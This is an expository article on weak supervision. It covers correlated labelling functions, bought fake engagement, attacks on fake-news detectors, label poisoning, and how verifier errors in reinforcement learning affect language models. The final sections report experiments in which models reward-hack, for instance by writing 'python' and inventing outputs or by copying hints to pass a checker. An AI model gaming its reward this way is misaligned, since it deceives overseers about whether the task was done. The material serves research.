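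Having more functions helps if only a few share errors. Four functions have six pairs but only four unknown accuracies, so different sets of three can give contradictory estimates and reveal a problem. But a large enough group of dependent functions can dominate the label model's estimates. Ratner, Bach and colleagues describe ten functions, five of which always cast the same vote and are right half the time. The other five err independently and are right 99 percent of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates that the five identical functions are 100 percent accurate and the five good ones 50 percent accurate. Because the identical functions never disagree, while any two of the good ones disagree on about 2 percent of items, the votes are most probable under this model if the true answer is whatever the identical functions chose.

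Knowing the true accuracies would not fully solve the problem, because the label model also has to combine the votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a rule that treats votes as independent can keep making errors no matter how many sources it has, even when it is given each source's true accuracy and every source is better than guessing. In their construction, the sources' votes tend to agree on one class of items, and on a fixed share of those items most sources give the wrong answer, which the rule treats as overwhelming evidence. A rule that accounts for the dependence can use the strength of the agreement to identify the class, and its error rate falls to zero as sources are added.

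This can happen even when sources do not copy one another. If some items are harder than others, the errors of separate sources will cluster on the hard ones. For panels of AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests for dependence beyond what difficulty explains, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

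A probability from a label model is therefore only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind it. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) points out that most methods depend on a specific statistical model of how votes relate to true labels, and proposes giving a range for each probability. In the table, a range from 80 to 92 percent would convey the uncertainty better than a single figure of 99 percent.

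### Modelling the dependence

Ratner and colleagues let users who know which functions overlap declare this in a dependency graph with four kinds of link. Two functions may be similar, one may fix the other's errors, one may reinforce the other, or the two may be exclusive, meaning that they rarely vote on the same item. Each link adds a term to the label model, which then learns how strong the link is. A link between two similar functions raises the probability that they agree whatever the true answer is, so their agreement is weaker evidence. On the disease-name task, declaring dependencies raised F1 by 2.3 points.

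Users find such links hard to specify. They often write several versions of the same rule, or rules that draw on overlapping databases, and the links change whenever a user edits a function. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes how researchers turned to learning the links from the votes. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) presents an early method, which became part of Snorkel. The method can choose links among 100 functions in about 15 seconds, but the user or the software has to set a threshold for how strong a link must be. On one medical task, lowering the threshold improved the labels at first and then made them worse, as the model began to fit accidental patterns.

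*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) separates two reasons why labeling functions agree. One is that they all respond to the true answer, which creates a regular pattern across every pair. The other is that some functions depend directly on each other, which affects only a few pairs if most functions are unrelated. The method inverts the covariance matrix of the votes and splits the result into a part with the regular pattern and a part that is mostly zeros. The entries in the second part that are clearly not zero indicate which functions depend on each other.

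This raised F1 by 2.2 to 4.6 points on four tasks, compared with assuming independence. The largest gain was on classifying bone tumours in X-rays, where the method found a group of three functions that all measured the sharpness of the tumour's edge and another group that all measured its shape. The proof that the split has only one solution doesn't cover these tasks, because it requires at least 41 functions, even when each depends on just one other, and the tasks had between 3 and 33. The method also needs most pairs of functions to be unrelated. If every function shares the same bias, the bias produces a regular pattern in the votes, as the truth does, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

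Adding links can also do harm. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, wrote 135 functions for film reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. Most looked for a word or a pair of words, so "worth" and "not worth" had separate functions with an obvious link. The researchers ranked the possible links by strength and added them to the label model, strongest first. They used true labels for the ranking, which a user of data programming normally couldn't do.

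The first few links improved the results for film reviews very slightly. Adding more made the final classifier worse than ignoring dependence, by up to 4 points of ROC-AUC on one dataset and 8 on the other. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Links learned by the 2017 method also made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the functions were already close to independent, and that a more complex model needs more data.

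These results are compatible with those of Varma and colleagues, whose functions included groups that measured nearly the same thing. Modelling dependence between functions helps when the dependence is strong and limited to a few of them, but it can hurt when the dependence is weak and spread across many. Users may not be able to tell from the votes which situation they are in, so Rühling Cachay and colleagues recommend comparing label models on a small set of true labels.

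A user can also try to avoid shared errors by writing functions that rely on different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026) is a system that looks for mistakes in the answer keys of database-query benchmarks. On 298 tasks with manually checked labels, the votes of functions from different categories had an average correlation of only 0.081, and removing a category lowered F1 by up to 0.044. A low correlation suggests that the functions share few errors, but it does not show that they are accurate. In the news example, the sentiment function has a correlation of 0.086 with each of the others, mainly because it is barely better than guessing.

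### Weak labels or a few hundred hand labels

A researcher who needs a small set of true labels anyway could train on it, though early comparisons made this look like a poor choice. In *The Word is Mightier than the Label*, Gao and Goswami (2021) classified film reviews using keyword functions and no hand labels, and reached 76.8 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 75.8 percent with 1,020 hand labels on reviews chosen to be informative, and 77.2 percent with 25,000 hand labels.

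Later work was less favourable to weak labelling. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues found that training a language model on 50 true labels could match or beat some weak-labelling methods on common benchmarks. Pretrained language models need far fewer examples than older classifiers did, so a small set of hand labels is now more useful.

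Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder tasks. They looked for the number of hand labels at which training on those labels alone matches the better of two other methods, training on weak labels only or training on weak labels and then on the hand labels. On four of six older benchmarks, this took fewer than 200 hand labels. On two new tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories, it took more than 1,000. On a third new task, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, the 200 available hand labels were not enough.

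Better functions also raised the crossover. For ChemProt, a task about how chemicals and proteins interact, the team revised an existing set of functions with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, and the crossover, measured by F1, rose from about 800 labels to about 1,600. The table shows accuracy with the revised functions. Each method that uses weak labels trains on those first and then on the hand labels.

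| Training method on ChemProt | 100 hand labels | 401 hand labels | 1,607 hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 0.504 | 0.684 | 0.816 |
| Weak labels combined by majority vote | 0.625 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| Weak labels combined by Snorkel | 0.617 | 0.711 | 0.814 |
| Weak labels combined by FlyingSquid | 0.606 | 0.696 | 0.813 |

The weak labels add 12 points when there are 100 hand labels and almost nothing when there are 1,607. This comparison slightly favors the weak labels, because writing good functions also requires some true labels. The team studied 250 labelled examples while writing the functions for the product reviews.

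The estimated accuracies helped little in these tests. FlyingSquid, the software Fu and colleagues built around the agreement calculation, usually did worse than a simple majority vote. Majority vote and Dawid-Skene, a label model from 1979, did best overall.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues had predicted that a majority vote would often be enough. When few items get more than one vote, there are few conflicts to resolve. When most items get many votes and the functions are better than guessing on average, the majority is nearly always right, as long as the errors are independent. Weighting the votes helps most between these two cases. In five of their applications, it made the labels 0.1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote did. A majority vote is also less vulnerable to shared errors in one respect, because although it counts functions that err together as separate votes,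 it does not give them extra weight for agreeing.

Recent systems combine weak labels with checking by hand. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-labelling system that lets users and a language model write labelling functions without code. A person then reviews the items on which the model is least confident and the functions disagree most. In a user study, DALL was at least as accurate as Snorkel and a hand-labelling tool, and took substantially less time. Reviewing these items settles conflicts efficiently, but it tends to miss errors that the functions share, because the functions agree on those items. A reviewer is more likely to find shared errors by also checking a random sample.

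## Manipulation of engagement by outside parties

Labelling functions can share errors by accident, for instance when two of them measure the same feature of an audience. Outside parties can also cause shared errors on purpose. A publisher can pay for shares to make the ballot story look credible, and someone who wants a true story to look false can do the same. The damage depends partly on how much the reactions cost and whether honest publishers also buy them.

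### The price of a signal

Gameability is how little money or effort it takes to move a signal without changing the thing it stands for. It differs from validity, which is how closely a signal follows the truth when nobody manipulates it, and from noise, which is how much the signal varies by chance. A survey of 20 randomly chosen readers is noisy but hard to game, because the researcher picks the readers. A count of a million views hardly varies by chance, but it is easy to game because anyone can buy views. Collecting more data reduces noise, but it makes manipulation harder only if the extra reactions are genuine.

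Companies openly sell fake engagement, so researchers can measure its price. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought reactions to 126 of their own posts in late 2025. They found that the likes, comments, shares and views came from 30,011 fake accounts on seven platforms. Ten euros was enough to buy 156,000 views on X.

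After four weeks, 43 percent of the purchased fake engagement was still online on X, 79 percent on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96 percent of the fake accounts, but 70 percent of the fake engagement remained on the posts. A labelling function that counts reactions would still include the fake ones that remained.

Some engagement signals cost far more to fake than others. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ten euros bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, so a comment cost 450 times as much as a view. It also gives the average price over a year of verifying a fake account by text message, which was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

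A high price for fake accounts in one country does little to protect a platform such as Facebook, because an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, which reveals the country. In the month before national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns needed local phone numbers.

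### Rival producers who cancel each other out

Platforms usually rank items by a weighted sum of several signals, and the weights affect what producers try to manipulate. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) analyse the choice of weights with a model of one user and two producers, where one producer's item is more valuable than the other's.

1. For each type of reaction, such as a click or a like, the platform predicts how likely the user is to react to each item. The prediction is the sum of the item's true value, a bias specific to that reaction, random noise, and any effort the producer puts into manipulating the reaction.
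2. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and ranks the item with the higher total first.
3. The user's utility is the probability that the more valuable item comes first. A producer's utility is the probability that its own item comes first, minus the cost of its effort. That cost is half a cost coefficient times the square of the effort.

The model gives each signal three properties. Value-faithfulness, which corresponds to validity, is the average gap between the predictions for the better and the worse item when neither producer manipulates. Noisiness is the variance of the random part. Strategy-robustness is the cost coefficient, which is low for highly gameable signals.

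When nobody manipulates the signals, the weight that serves the user best is proportional to a signal's value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4, while both numbers are 1 for clicks. Likes then get a weight of 0.5 and clicks a weight of 1, although likes are more faithful to value. With these weights, the platform ranks the better item first 84 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it considers only value-faithfulness.

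When producers can manipulate signals, each one increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. Its effort on a signal is then *f* × weight ÷ cost coefficient, where *f* is how much a small increase in total score raises the chance of coming first. The value of *f* is the same for both producers, because one's gain in probability is the other's loss. Their costs are also the same, so they make the same effort.

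When both producers put equal effort into manipulation, the effects cancel out in the platform's comparison of the two totals. The better item therefore comes first as often as it would without manipulation, and the user's utility doesn't depend on strategy-robustness. The producers, however, spend effort without improving their ranking, so they would be better off if the platform gave more weight to signals that are hard to game.

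Milli and colleagues applied the user's best weights to a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued the other five reactions by their correlation with "love". They used each month's data from 2017 to set weights for ranking the next month's links, limited to those with at least 100,000 views. Accounting for noise shifted weight from likes toward "wow" reactions.

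The top-ranked links had more user value, less misinformation and better-rated sources than those chosen by value-faithfulness alone or by Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The misinformation result is more informative because it relies on outside fact-checkers, whereas the team derived user value from the same kinds of reaction it used for ranking. However, the reactions predated the new weights, so publishers had no chance to adapt. Milli and colleagues cite leaked Facebook documents in which European political parties complained that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative.

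### When only one side manipulates

A newspaper that refuses to buy shares and a website that buys them in bulk face different costs. To illustrate how much this matters, with an example that is not from the paper, suppose there is one signal with a weight of 1, the items differ in value by 1, and the noise for each item has a variance of 1.

| Manipulation | How often the better item comes first |
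|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Both producers add effort worth 1.5 | 76% |
| Only the worse producer adds effort worth 1.5 | 36% |

The last row gives the model's prediction when the better producer never manipulates and the worse one has a cost coefficient of about 0.18. Effort of 1.5 then has a cost of 0.20 and raises the worse producer's chance of coming first from 24 to 64 percent. If the coefficient doubles, the worse producer's best effort falls to about 0.79 and its chance of coming first is 44 percent. Strategy-robustness therefore matters a great deal to the user when only one producer is willing to manipulate.

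Even equal costs do not guarantee that the producers' efforts cancel out. Milli and colleagues check in their proof that neither producer would gain by changing its effort, but they use the same formula for both, and one term has the wrong sign for the producer of the worse item. With the sign corrected, equal effort is an equilibrium in the one-signal illustration only if the cost coefficient is above about 0.11. Below that value, the producer of the worse item would gain by changing its effort. The result that efforts cancel out therefore does not cover the cheapest signals, such as purchased views.

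### Tricks that make the item worse

Milli and colleagues also assume that manipulation leaves an item's value unchanged. This fits a purchased share better than an insulting headline, which may attract comments but also makes the article less pleasant to read. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), each creator chooses both the quality of an item and how much trickery to use. Both increase engagement, but trickery takes less effort and harms the user, while quality benefits them. The user rejects any item that would leave them worse off than reading nothing.

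Creators in this model use tricks to win the ranking and add just enough quality to keep the user from leaving. Items with more tricks therefore tend to have more quality. The study looked for this pattern in survey responses from 1,730 Twitter users and found that angrier tweets received slightly more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement. This is weak support because the study measured quality by favourites, which are themselves an engagement signal.

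Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Suppose an item made with no special effort is worth 1 unit to the user. If the platform recommends items at random, creators have no reason to add tricks that raise engagement, and the user gets the full unit. If it ranks by engagement, creators add these tricks, which reduce the user's benefit, and they add quality only to keep that benefit from falling below zero.

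Making tricks harder to use can also lower the average quality of what users read, since creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for the tricks. Users are not necessarily worse off, because they also face fewer tricks. But a platform that judged its defences by quality alone could conclude that they had failed when they had successfully deterred tricks.

### Misleading a detector

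Outsiders can also target the programs that label news. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied detectors that treat users and stories as a network and judge a story partly by who shared it and what else those accounts have shared. The team trained three standard types, GAT, GCN and GraphSAGE, on Twitter data about PolitiFact and GossipCop stories. Before any manipulation, the detectors were 80 to 88 percent accurate.

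The experiment simulated three kinds of actor. Bots were cheap and numerous but had little history. Cyborgs, accounts run partly by a person and partly by a program, had more history and a moderate cost. Crowd workers, people paid to take part, were the most expensive and had long records of sharing true news. Real accounts from the data with suitable histories represented each group. The simulated actors could add a limited number of shares but could not delete shares, edit stories or alter the detector. They knew the detector's general design but not its internal parameters, and a learning program coordinated their choices.

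The table shows how often the detectors misjudged false stories after coordinated manipulation and after randomly added shares.

| Detector | PolitiFact, random | PolitiFact, coordinated | GossipCop, random | GossipCop, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 14% | 33% | 6% | 21% |
| GCN | 45% | 92% | 28% | 64% |
| GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 25% | 36% |

These figures include stories that the detector would have misjudged anyway. On PolitiFact, the 13 and 14 percent rates under random changes are no higher than the ordinary error rates of GraphSAGE and GAT, so coordination probably accounts for most of the increase above those rates. GCN often failed even under random changes. All three detectors had similar accuracy on clean data, so there was little indication that GCN would fail so much more often under manipulation.

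The actors could also make true stories look false. On GossipCop, coordinated manipulation caused GCN to misclassify 89 percent of the true stories, compared with 22 percent for random changes.

Crowd workers had more effect than the other groups when each made the same number of changes. The experiment ranked the groups' costs as low, moderate or high but did not measure what they charge, so it does not show whether crowd workers would be the best value for a real campaign.

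Widely shared stories were more resistant to manipulation. In a separate test with crowd workers on PolitiFact, GCN misclassified 30 percent of false stories with fewer than 10 shares and 6 percent of those with at least 100. The figures were 16 and 3 percent for GAT, and 21 and 3 percent for GraphSAGE. A few extra accounts make up a smaller part of a large audience, but widely shared stories may also have been easier to classify from the start, since 3 percent is far below the ordinary error rate of either GAT or GraphSAGE. Every story has few shares at first, so a detector meant to work early has to rely on the evidence that outsiders can change most easily.

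Detectors that read comments have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that use generated comments and attacks that selectively insert real users' comments. *CogniDir* (2025) calls the vulnerability of these detectors to malicious comments understudied. Platforms can look for signs of coordination, such as many accounts promoting the same content at once, but *TeleTwin* (2026) warns that language models make such surface signs easy to avoid.

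### Manipulation at prediction time and at training time

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In an evasion attack, someone changes the input to a trained model to get a different prediction. In a poisoning attack, someone changes the data a model learns from, which may include the labels. Wang and colleagues tested only evasion, because their detectors were trained on clean data.

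Shu and colleagues' 2020 system avoids this form of manipulation because it uses engagement only to label training stories and classifies new stories by their text. Buying shares for the ballot story after training would not change how the system classifies it. The publisher could still try to change the classification by rewriting the story.

Shares bought while researchers are collecting training data can change a story's weak labels, and the classifier then learns to associate the story's wording with the wrong answer. This can affect its verdicts on other stories with similar wording, even ones nobody has shared yet. Even if the platform later deletes the fake accounts behind the shares, the classifier keeps what it has learned until the researchers correct the labels and retrain it.

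An attacker can manipulate a trained model with a small number of well-chosen wrong labels. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed only the labels, and only 2 percent of them, in a collection of images. The trained model then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.4 percent of images that contained a particular pattern, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percent. An overall accuracy test could easily miss such a problem. Someone who buys shares of a post has much cruder control, because they can't set the label directly and have to push a labelling function across its threshold. The image result therefore doesn't show how easily an outsider could do similar damage through engagement.

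Outsiders can more directly manipulate chatbots that learn from user ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user could change what a language model told everyone, using only prompts, upvotes and downvotes. A person supplied the misleading feedback in that attack, but a chatbot can also influence the feedback it receives.

### How one campaign misleads several labelling functions

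All three functions in the 2020 system take their input from the accounts that share a story, so adding accounts to the audience can change all three votes at once.

Suppose 300 ordinary users share a true story and someone who wants to discredit it adds 100 fake accounts. Their profiles are nearly identical, so they form a single cluster, which gives each fake account a credibility score of 0.01. Each also has a political bias score of 0.9. Half of them post sentiment 0.5 above the ordinary users' average, and half post 0.5 below it. The numbers are invented, but the thresholds are those of the 2020 system.

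| Labelling function | Ordinary users only | With 100 fake accounts | Condition for "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (standard deviation) | 0.10 | 0.26 | Above 0.15 |
| Political bias (average) | 0.40 | 0.525 | Above 0.5 |
| Credibility (average) | 0.15 | 0.115 | Below 0.125 |

All three votes change from "true" to "false", although the story is the same. A label model that assumes independent errors would give the story the same 92 percent chance of being false as any other story with three "false" votes. A campaign can produce this result for any true story it chooses.

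Functions based on different kinds of reaction might not avoid the problem, because sellers offer likes, comments, views and followers together. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared prices using a standard bundle of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. Two signals that rarely failed together in past data could both fail when someone buys such a bundle, so their low correlation in that data offers limited protection.

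If a campaign affects many stories, the labelling functions' agreement also makes them look more reliable than they are. When researchers duplicated one bad labelling function in *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021), the performance of label models that assume independence fell quickly. The paper's own system kept its initial performance even with ten copies, because it trains the combined votes to agree with a classifier that also uses the items themselves. For news, this would help only if the text led the classifier to a different label than the votes did. That might not happen in a campaign against a single publisher or subject, because the affected stories would share wording that the classifier could learn to associate with the false label.

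## Random, systematic and exploitable errors in a reward

A verifier's mistakes can harm the model it trains without any outsider's involvement. How much harm they do depends on the kind of mistake.

Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, a server makes random errors if it occasionally crashes and marks whichever program it was testing as failed. An error is systematic if it recurs whenever a task or output has a certain property, as when a string checker rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic error exploitable if it rewards wrong outputs and the model can produce outputs with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

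### Random errors shrink the update

Suppose a verifier reverses its verdict at random on a share *e* of all outputs. A correct output then receives an average reward of 1 − *e* and a wrong one receives *e*, so the gap between them is 1 − 2*e* instead of 1. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, so only this gap affects what the model learns.

In a group of eight programs, two of them correct, a perfect verifier scores each correct program 0.75 above the average and each faulty one 0.25 below. If the verifier flips 10 percent of its verdicts, the expected differences fall to 0.60 and 0.20. Both shrink by a fifth, so the expected update is a fifth smaller but keeps its direction. Individual updates vary more, but the variation averages out over many rounds. At an error rate of *e* = 0.5 the expected update is zero, and above that it points the wrong way.

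If the verifier errs at different rates on correct and wrong outputs, the factor is Youden's index (J), which equals 1 − 2*e* when both rates are *e*. Gupta and Joshi note that this factor is exact for algorithms that only subtract the group's average reward. Many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the update again.

### The sign of J and the speed of learning

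Rad and colleagues extended this reasoning from one update to a whole training run. Let *p* be the share of a model's outputs on a task that are wrong. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output,

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive as long as the model produces both kinds of output, so the sign of J decides whether wrong outputs become rarer or more common. If J stays above zero, *p* falls towards 0 however noisy the verifier is. The size of J affects only the speed, and the team estimates that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If J is below zero, *p* rises towards 1. The rate is also zero when *p* is exactly 1, because training can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never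 produces.

To test the prediction, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python tasks. They treated a test suite's verdict as the truth and flipped it at random, at different rates for correct and faulty programs. The table shows how many of 594 validation tasks the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8 percent of them.

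| J | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Training improved the model when J was above zero, had almost no effect at zero, and nearly destroyed the model's ability below zero. The claim that the size of J affects only the speed of learning has weaker support. Noisier verifiers left the model with lower accuracy, and the runs ended too early to show whether it would catch up. The two runs with a J of 0.3 also ended at different levels, and accepting faulty programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

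Even in theory, the size of J can affect where training ends. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from the original. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the original model.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With 40 percent reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

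### J changes as the model changes

The equation gives the direction of learning only for the current value of J. When errors are systematic, J changes with the policy, as it did when the test suite accepted programs that printed the expected answers.

In an invented example, 30 percent of outputs are good at the start, and the verifier accepts 80 percent of these. Another 69 percent are ordinary bad outputs, of which it accepts 20 percent. The remaining 1 percent are also bad, but use a trick that always passes. The verifier therefore accepts 21 percent of all bad outputs, and J is 0.80 − 0.21 = 0.59.

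Suppose training multiplies each kind's share by exp(*s* × its acceptance rate), where *s* is the amount of training so far, and then rescales the shares so they add up to 100 percent.

| Training so far (*s*) | Good | Ordinary bad | Trick | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 69% | 26% | 4% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 85% | 3% | 12% | −0.04 | 0.81 |
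| 17 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 7% | 0% | 93% | −0.20 | 0.99 |

Training first removes ordinary bad outputs, so both good outputs and the trick become more common. The share of good outputs grows as long as the verifier accepts them more often than it accepts the average output. This growth stops at about *s* = 6.7, when the average reward reaches 0.80 and J reaches zero. After that, the trick displaces good outputs while the average reward keeps rising. If the verifier had started with the same error rates but made random errors, the share of good outputs would have reached 96 percent at *s* = 7 and nearly 100 percent at *s* = 17. J measured before training would have been 0.59 in both cases.

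Two changes to the example help explain the experiments below. If the trick starts at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the good share doesn't fall to 50 percent until about *s* = 40, and a run that stopped at *s* = 17 would end with 99 percent good outputs. Making the trick rarer at the start therefore delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. If the trick passes only 80 percent of the time, it has no advantage over good outputs, and the good share levels off at about 97 percent.

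The verifier in this example never changes, unlike a human rater or a majority vote among the model's own answers, so J changes only because the outputs do. There is some evidence that this happens with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without an answer key caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. That study compared different models rather than following one through training.

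### Accuracy can fall while J is positive

The example treats each kind of output as a separate quantity. In a neural network, all outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. So a model can get worse even if J never drops below zero.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training against a verifier. Their verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so its J is always at least zero. They identify two effects that determine whether wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones:

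- **Leakage.** The changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors more likely still. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and protect correct answers.
- **Hack bias.** Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. As they become more common, they have more influence on what the model learns next.

In simulations, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When 10 percent were wrong, correctness improved throughout the recorded run. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, as in the example above, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

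The team also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were correct but whose beginning was wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before the reward training, the model had learned from a mixture of demonstrations, 30 percent of them correct and 30 percent copied from the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. J was still slightly above zero, at about 0.006. The hint and the demonstrations made the trick unusually easy to find, so the experiment shows that such a collapse is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

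### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues varied the pattern of errors while keeping the task the same. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after 500 training steps.

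| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
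| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| *Before training, for comparison* | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, and the model still came close to the accuracy it reached with a perfect verifier. Systematic rejections also mostly slowed learning, because the model could learn to avoid the format that the verifier rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic.

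Systematic acceptances were more harmful. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. Rewards within a group were then nearly identical, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy plateaued. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the model opened with it and then solved the problem as usual.

Rewarding the word "python" led to collapse. The model began to write Python code and make up the output, since it couldn't run the code. Correct answers still earned the full reward with or without the word, so J never fell below zero here either. But only about a fifth of the model's answers were correct at the start, while every answer containing "python" earned the reward, so writing code was a much surer way to get the reward than doing arithmetic.

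The team used a measure called conditional advantage to predict which phrases would cause a collapse. It is the average amount by which outputs containing a phrase score above or below the rest of their group on the true reward. The team trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table gives four examples.

| Trigger phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
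|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but only the more common phrase led the model to end up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rarer phrase faded out because the reward for correct answers discouraged it before training could reinforce it. Phrases that tended to appear in correct answers caused a plateau whether they were common or rare.

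The verifier's overall error rate did not predict the outcome well. When the team had it accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer mistakes at the start and its J was higher. But the models did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in one direction.

An error also did less damage when it occurred only part of the time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but the models didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This fits the three-output example, in which training favors a trick only if the verifier accepts it more often than the alternative. As the model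 gets better at arithmetic, trying to solve the problem becomes more likely to earn a reward than using the trick.

For the error to have an effect, the model must also produce the trigger during training. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so the error did not affect it. The error did affect a larger model, OLMo3-32B, which showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse as the smaller models.

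### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Whereas Egashira and colleagues designed their errors by hand, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

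Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps, with five runs for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the resulting models came from the tests.

The original tests gave an average reward 8.37 points higher during training. But on 292 tasks that neither model had trained on, with solutions judged by extra tests, the model trained on the original tests had a solve rate only 0.20 percentage points lower. The 90 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for calling the effect small.

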